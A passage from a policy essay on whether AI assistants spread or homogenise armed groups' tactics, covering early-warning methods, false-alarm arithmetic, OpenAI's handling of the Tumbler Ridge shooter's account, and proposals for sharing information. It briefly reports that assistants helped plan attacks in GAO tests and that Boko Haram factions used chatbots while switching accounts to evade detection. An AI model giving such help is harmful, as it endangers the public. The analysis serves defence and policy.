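Rivalry can also lead groups to adopt different tactics. Conrad and Greene's *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks* compares armed groups with firms trying to make their brands stand out. Hamas would have gained little support in the early 1990s from the kinds of attack that Fatah was already known for, so suicide bombing helped to set it apart. Because competitors can copy a tactic, each group has a reason to look for a new signature one. If AI made copying easier, a signature tactic would lose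 its value sooner, and groups would have more reason to look for new ones.

Conrad and Greene's statistical results support only part of this argument. They found that competition led to more severe attacks, measured by target and method, and rivals that all become more severe may end up using similar tactics. Fatah, for example, took up suicide bombing during the Second Intifada, which made its tactics more like those of Hamas. Rivalry therefore seems to create tactical differences that later shrink as groups copy each other.

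Doctrine might preserve differences for longer. In a 2026 article republished by Asia Times, Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, compared how al-Qaeda and the Islamic State regard AI. Islamic State supporters and affiliates treat AI as a tool to master immediately. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan affiliate called AI literacy a religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher later withdrew the claim, reportedly after other jihadists ridiculed it, but kept the practical guidance.

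Al-Qaeda's networks are also experimenting with AI, and one of them published a guide to chatbots in 2024. But a foundation that supports al-Qaeda devoted six instalments of a 2025 series to translated Western writing on whether technology changes the nature of war. Harmouch connects this to al-Qaeda's belief that it can outlast a technologically superior enemy, whereas the Islamic State wants visible results now.

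Her evidence is mostly about what the movements publish, and she finds that both use AI for many of the same practical purposes. Their affiliates' tactics don't follow the contrast neatly. JNIM belongs to al-Qaeda, supposedly the more patient movement, yet it has carried out far more drone attacks than ISWAP. JNIM and al-Shabaab are both al-Qaeda affiliates, but they differ in their use of drones at least as much as the two movements differ in their writing. Local conditions seem to matter more than doctrine in this case.

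The most general pressure against uniformity comes from opponents, who prepare for whatever becomes common. Suppose tactic A is worth 10 points to a group when no other group uses it, and loses 1 point for every tenth of groups that use it, because defenders learn to stop it. Tactic B starts at 6 points and loses value at the same rate. If every group followed an assistant's recommendation to use A, A would be worth nothing, and a group that switched to B would get nearly 6 points. The two tactics are equally good, at 3 points each, when 70 per cent of groups use A and 30 per cent use B.

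These numbers are invented. The balance depends on groups noticing that A has stopped working and on defenders learning from each other. If Mali's army learns to stop a tactic but Nigeria's does not, groups in Nigeria have no reason to abandon it, and the tactic could spread across many countries before anything reduced its use.

### Data that could settle the question

No study appears to have measured whether AI assistants make different armed groups' tactics more alike. The evidence for and against this comes from studies of stories, code and exam questions, or of armed groups before they had AI.

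A useful study would need the date each group started using AI. Public evidence gives approximate dates for the two Boko Haram factions and little for anyone else. The study would also need a measure of tactical similarity that covers the years before and after those dates, and groups that did not use AI for comparison. If similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.50 between pairs of AI-using groups and from 0.40 to 0.46 between other pairs, the estimated effect of AI would be 0.04, because 0.06 of the rise would probably have happened anyway.

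Ten groups using AI would form 45 pairs, but a change by any one group would affect nine of them, so the pairs would provide less evidence than 45 independent cases. Researchers would also have to record which groups shared trainers, because shared drone trainers could make two affiliates' tactics alike even if neither had used a chatbot. The Islamic State, for example, sent people to ISWAP to teach both drones and AI.

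The nine attack types in the existing database are too broad to show changes in detail, where Burtch's results suggest convergence would appear first. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation within Violent Non-State Organizations*, uses software to compare written descriptions of attacks, which is a possible way to detect such changes. But journalists and analysts now use AI too. If they use it to polish their reports, descriptions of attacks could become more alike while the attacks stayed as different as before. Researchers could guard against this by having people code a sample of attacks from photographs, video or court records instead of the wording of news reports.

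## What this means for early warning

Studies comparing groups before and after they adopted AI would take years, but defenders have to decide sooner which tactics to prepare for. Early warning means noticing a tactic in one place in time to prepare for it in another. Governments and researchers mostly do this by collecting data on attacks, examining captured weapons, reading propaganda and tracking the people who carry skills between groups.

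### What each method can see

Conflict event data are the easiest to obtain. Organisations such as ACLED record violent incidents from news reports and local sources, and an analyst can search the records for a tactic's first use in each country. The records can capture a tactic whether a group learned it from a trainer or by imitation, but they can't show which. A tactic also appears in them only after an attack, so they can help warn only places it hasn't yet reached. Coverage is uneven too, as the conflicting counts of drone attacks in Colombia showed.

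When soldiers or police recover a bomb or a crashed drone, laboratories can compare its parts and workmanship with those of devices from elsewhere. The FBI's Terrorist Explosive Device Analytical Center has done this since 2003. Two devices that share an unusual detail with no practical purpose probably have the same maker or the same teacher, so this method is best at finding direct diffusion. It requires wreckage, which armies often cannot reach in territory that an armed group controls. Analysts can also mistake a shared supplier for a shared teacher, or be misled when hired specialists work for several groups, as some did in Iraq.

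Propaganda is most informative about indirect diffusion, because imitators see the same films and magazines as analysts. It can show that a group is interested in a tactic before anyone has used it, but interest is a poor guide to timing. Hamas, for example, still had little success with drones a decade after its members began discussing them online. Propaganda also shows only what groups choose to publish.

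Tracking trainers, defectors and shared camps can reveal a tactic before its first use in a new place, but only if the tactic spreads by direct diffusion. This tracking relies on informants, intercepted messages and travel records, most of them secret. Sometimes the warning is short, as when ISWAP first attacked with drones at about the time its trainers arrived. Defenders in Niger had longer, because ISSP's reported use of drones at Niamey came 13 months after ISWAP's first drone attack.

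A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about suspected extremists taking aviation courses in Arizona. The 9/11 Commission found that no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the September 11 attacks, and that the New York office, which also received it, took no action. The agent had not foreseen suicide pilots and was more worried about a bomb on an aircraft. The Commission doubted that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought the memo might have made the FBI take more seriously the arrest that August of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al Qaeda member who had been taking flying lessons.

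### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose a tactic takes 12 months to reach a second region, and defenders there need 9 months to buy equipment and train people. If they notice the tactic as soon as it appears elsewhere, they have 3 months to spare. If it arrives in 8 months, a third less time, they are a month late even if they notice it just as early.

Noticing takes time as well, so the margin is

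T − D − P,

where T is the time the tactic takes to arrive, D is the delay before defenders notice it, and P is the time they need to prepare. If event data take 2 months to show the new tactic, the 3 months to spare become 1.

AI would shorten T. In the stage calculation above, halving the time a group spends learning cut its total adoption time by 17 per cent. The same cut here would reduce T from 12 months to 10 and leave defenders 1 month. If AI saved only a tenth of the learning time, as it did on one laboratory task in the trial with novices, T would fall by less than two weeks. A slow report would then take more time from defenders than AI would.

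These calculations assume a fixed arrival time, but defenders can only estimate it. Suppose the tactic is equally likely to arrive after 6, 12 or 18 months. The average is still 12 months, but defenders who need 9 months to prepare will be late one time in three. If the arrival times shrink by a third, to 4, 8 and 12 months, the same defenders will be late two times in three. The average margin can therefore look safe even when the chance of being late is high.

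### Why most alarms would be wrong

Few new tactics spread. Suppose analysts receive reports of 1,000 new tactics, of which 20 will spread. Their method catches 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| Invented case | Will spread | Won't spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the method's 114 alarms are right, or 14 per cent. Catching all 20 real cases would raise that share to just 17 per cent (20 of 118). Cutting the share of other cases wrongly flagged from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to about 62 per cent (16 of about 26).

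An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on. With these figures, defenders prepare about seven times for each tactic that spreads. If preparation works, it is worthwhile whenever the losses from a surprise would be more than about seven times the expense of preparing. Moving a few guards easily meets that condition, but buying jamming equipment for every base in a poor country may not.

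Analysts can also check each alarm with a second method. If that method were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 23 alarms would remain, 13 of them right. The check would also throw out about three of the 16 real threats and take time. Defenders with 3 months to spare have time for a check that takes 2 months, but those who are already a month late do not. Faster diffusion would therefore make false alarms more harmful, because defenders would have to act on the first sign.

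AI might also increase the number of innovations to sift through. If assistants encouraged groups to try twice as many new things and still only 20 spread, the same method would raise 214 alarms, of which 16, or fewer than one in 13, would be correct.

### What AI hides and what it leaves behind

If assistants could replace trainers, tactics would appear in groups that had no visible contact with earlier users, and analysts who track ties between groups would miss the spread. But in the best-documented case so far, Boko Haram's factions learned to use AI from visiting trainers, whom analysts could have seen arrive.

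However, defenders would have learned less from such a visit than they used to. When drone trainers visit a group, defenders can expect drones. A trainer who teaches a group to use AI is teaching it to ask questions, which could be about trenches, recruitment or a broken engine. Defenders may still be able to tell from a group's ties whether it will gain from AI, but not what it will do with it.

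The public learned late of that training, which began around 2023. In December 2025, Klepper (2025) reported in *Making nightmares into reality* that lawmakers had learned at a House hearing of AI workshops held by the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Juelich published a detailed account in July 2026, about three years after the first sessions. Intelligence agencies may have known much earlier, since they don't publish most of what they learn.

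AI assistants could make recovered devices harder to interpret. When devices from two groups share an arbitrary detail, analysts take it as a sign that the groups learned from the same teacher. But the Kaggle contestants in Burtch's study converged on the same arbitrary number after ChatGPT appeared, without needing any contact with each other. If two armed groups left small choices to similar assistants, their devices might also share details, and an analyst could infer an alliance that did not exist.

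AI also creates a new kind of evidence, because anyone who asks a commercial assistant for help leaves a record with the company, possibly months before an attack. Governments lack these data, as an article in Time points out. In principle, the records could show even indirect diffusion early, for example when accounts in a new country start asking about a tactic previously seen only elsewhere.

The signs would often be hard to detect. A question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch looks like a question about sport, and according to HSToday, some of what Boko Haram's factions asked for was general information. The factions also moved between accounts. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) notes that they used assistants from both American and Chinese companies, so no company or government saw all of the traffic. An encrypted connection can also hide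 which country a user is in.

A model running on a group's own computer leaves no record with any company. According to a War on the Rocks article, such models are less powerful but free, work on fairly simple devices and fall outside the leading labs' security practices. Its author declares a commercial interest as co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, but the point about records holds regardless. Better detection by companies could therefore push careful groups to use their own computers, leaving companies to catch the careless ones.

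### Tumbler Ridge and when to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members and then six people at a secondary school before committing suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured. The case shows how hard it is to decide when a company should pass on what it has seen, but it is not evidence of how tactics spread, because the attacker did not belong to an armed group.

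OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered referring it to the police but did not find the credible and imminent planning that the company's rules required for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm that has campaigned for OpenAI to disclose more, so it is not neutral, but CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral.

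The company was also slow after the attack. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government said that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a prearranged meeting, and did not mention the account. OpenAI asked for a police contact the following day. The company says it then approached the police on its own initiative. After the attacker's name became public, it discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

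O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria and would refer the same account if discovered today. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. DW reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, and that the premier of British Columbia called the apology "grossly insufficient".

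Looser criteria can do harm. OpenAI had explained its caution by arguing that reporting people too readily can cause distress, for example when police arrive at somebody's home unannounced. People may also stop asking assistants about illness, family quarrels and violent fiction if they expect an officer to read the conversation. An innocent person whom a company reports may have no way to find out or to correct the record.

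The number of users makes this worse. If a service had 100 million users, of whom 100 were planning serious violence, a system that caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers can narrow the list, as they did in June 2025, but they have to read private conversations to do it. The Tumbler Ridge account looks like an obvious warning now because everyone knows what happened next. Judging the rule would require knowing how many similar accounts the company banned whose owners never hurt anybody.

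A requirement that threats be imminent also works better against lone attackers than against armed groups. A group learning a tactic may be a year from using it, so nothing in its questions would seem imminent. To warn about tactics, a company could report patterns without names, such as a sudden rise in questions about one countermeasure from users in two neighbouring countries. Governments would learn what to prepare for without learning who had asked. This would weaken the privacy objection but not remove it, because the company would still have to analyse private conversations, and a pattern from a small town might identify people.

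It is also unclear which government should receive a report, because states disagree about who is a terrorist. Heath (2026) notes in *Closing the Gap* that Russia has restricted major technology platforms over alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks or support for extremism. A government like that might ask a company for the same data that Canada asks for and use it against its critics.

### One defence for many places

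If AI made tactics more uniform, some of this work would be easier. Ten regions that faced the same tactic could share training, equipment and a single defence instead of each having to develop its own. The first attack would also be a reliable warning for the other nine regions, whereas it would be of little use to them if each faced a different tactic.

If armed groups used the same tactics, surprises would also be more likely to hit many regions at once. Suppose ten regions each have a one-in-ten chance each year of meeting a tactic they cannot stop, and the defenders share enough spare equipment to help three. If the tactics are unrelated, more than three regions need help in only about one year in 80. If all ten face the same tactic at the same time, either none needs help or all do, and the equipment runs short one year in ten. Both cases average one surprised region a year, so a planner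 who looked only at averages would miss the higher risk of a shortage.

Uniformity helps defenders most when a tactic spreads slowly, because the regions it reaches later can learn from the first. If an assistant gave the same new idea to ten groups in the same month, no region would be early enough to warn the rest.

### Proposals and where they stand

Juelich wants AI companies to test their systems against organised users who share methods and switch accounts, and she wants evidence shared sooner. These changes would improve warning as well as safeguards. She raises pressing questions for governments, including which groups have received AI training and how far the practice has spread. Intelligence services are well placed to answer the first question, because training has so far involved people who travel and can be followed. Small Wars Journal reports that she also called for more research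 and closer cooperation among governments, intelligence services and developers.

The US proposal closest to becoming law is the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. The House passed it in November 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). Senator Rick Scott introduced a companion bill in June 2026. The assessments would be public, and committees would get a briefing within 30 days of each one, according to his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026). Both versions went to the Senate's homeland security committee, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) listed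 no further action as of September 2026.

Heath points out that the act would only monitor the threat, because it places no duty on AI developers. Yearly reports are also a slow form of warning. A sign that appears at a random point in the year waits six months on average for the next report, twice the margin defenders had in the lead-time example. The assessments could still help Congress decide what to fund, and publishing them would let outside researchers check them.

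Other proposals would move information faster. Rebecca Hersman told the Washington Examiner that the evidence is scattered. She proposes a fusion centre where cleared government officials would work with AI company representatives. They could combine classified reports with company data and test models in secret. They could also check a faint sign in a chat log against an intelligence report about the same group, which would cut false alarms. The secrecy would be a drawback for armies and police forces without access, and many of the tactics are heading for countries such as Niger and Chad, not the United States.

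Heath suggests building on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Its members already share hashes, digital fingerprints that let each platform recognise known terrorist images and videos. Hashes don't help with new chatbot conversations, so Heath wants the system to cover patterns of misuse too, with government institutes and AI labs contributing. Another obstacle is that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk area, though all three companies' usage policies forbid it.

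Some of the channels already exist. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) describe a group that GIFCT set up in early 2026 to build a shared understanding of threats, and the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers exchange safety information. They recommend connecting AI labs with social media platforms and adding outside researchers, who can watch niche websites that would never join such a scheme. Those sites matter for indirect diffusion because a group may discuss a tactic there before asking an assistant about it.

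The law may discourage companies from sharing information about misuse. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2025 that the United States must make it easier for developers to do so, Klepper reports. Sharing among American companies would also leave out Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, whose chatbot Boko Haram's factions used. Chow reports growing calls for planned US–China talks on AI safety to cover misuse by armed groups and other non-state actors. The two governments share an interest in preventing such misuse, though each might hesitate to reveal how much it can see of its own companies' users.

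As the sceptics point out, all of these proposals would take attention away from more ordinary threats. If an analyst needs two months to investigate each alarm, the 114 alarms in the earlier example would take 19 years of work, including more than 16 years on tactics that never spread. Four assistants helped to plan attacks in tests by the US Government Accountability Office. That is a reason to fix the assistants, but it doesn't show that chat logs would be the best place to look for the next tactic.

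Better tracking of trainers and faster examination of captured devices would be useful whether or not AI turned out to matter. Searching company records is harder to justify on those grounds, because it takes some privacy from innocent users even when it finds nothing. The case for searching them would be stronger if companies published how many accounts they referred and how many of those referrals proved correct.
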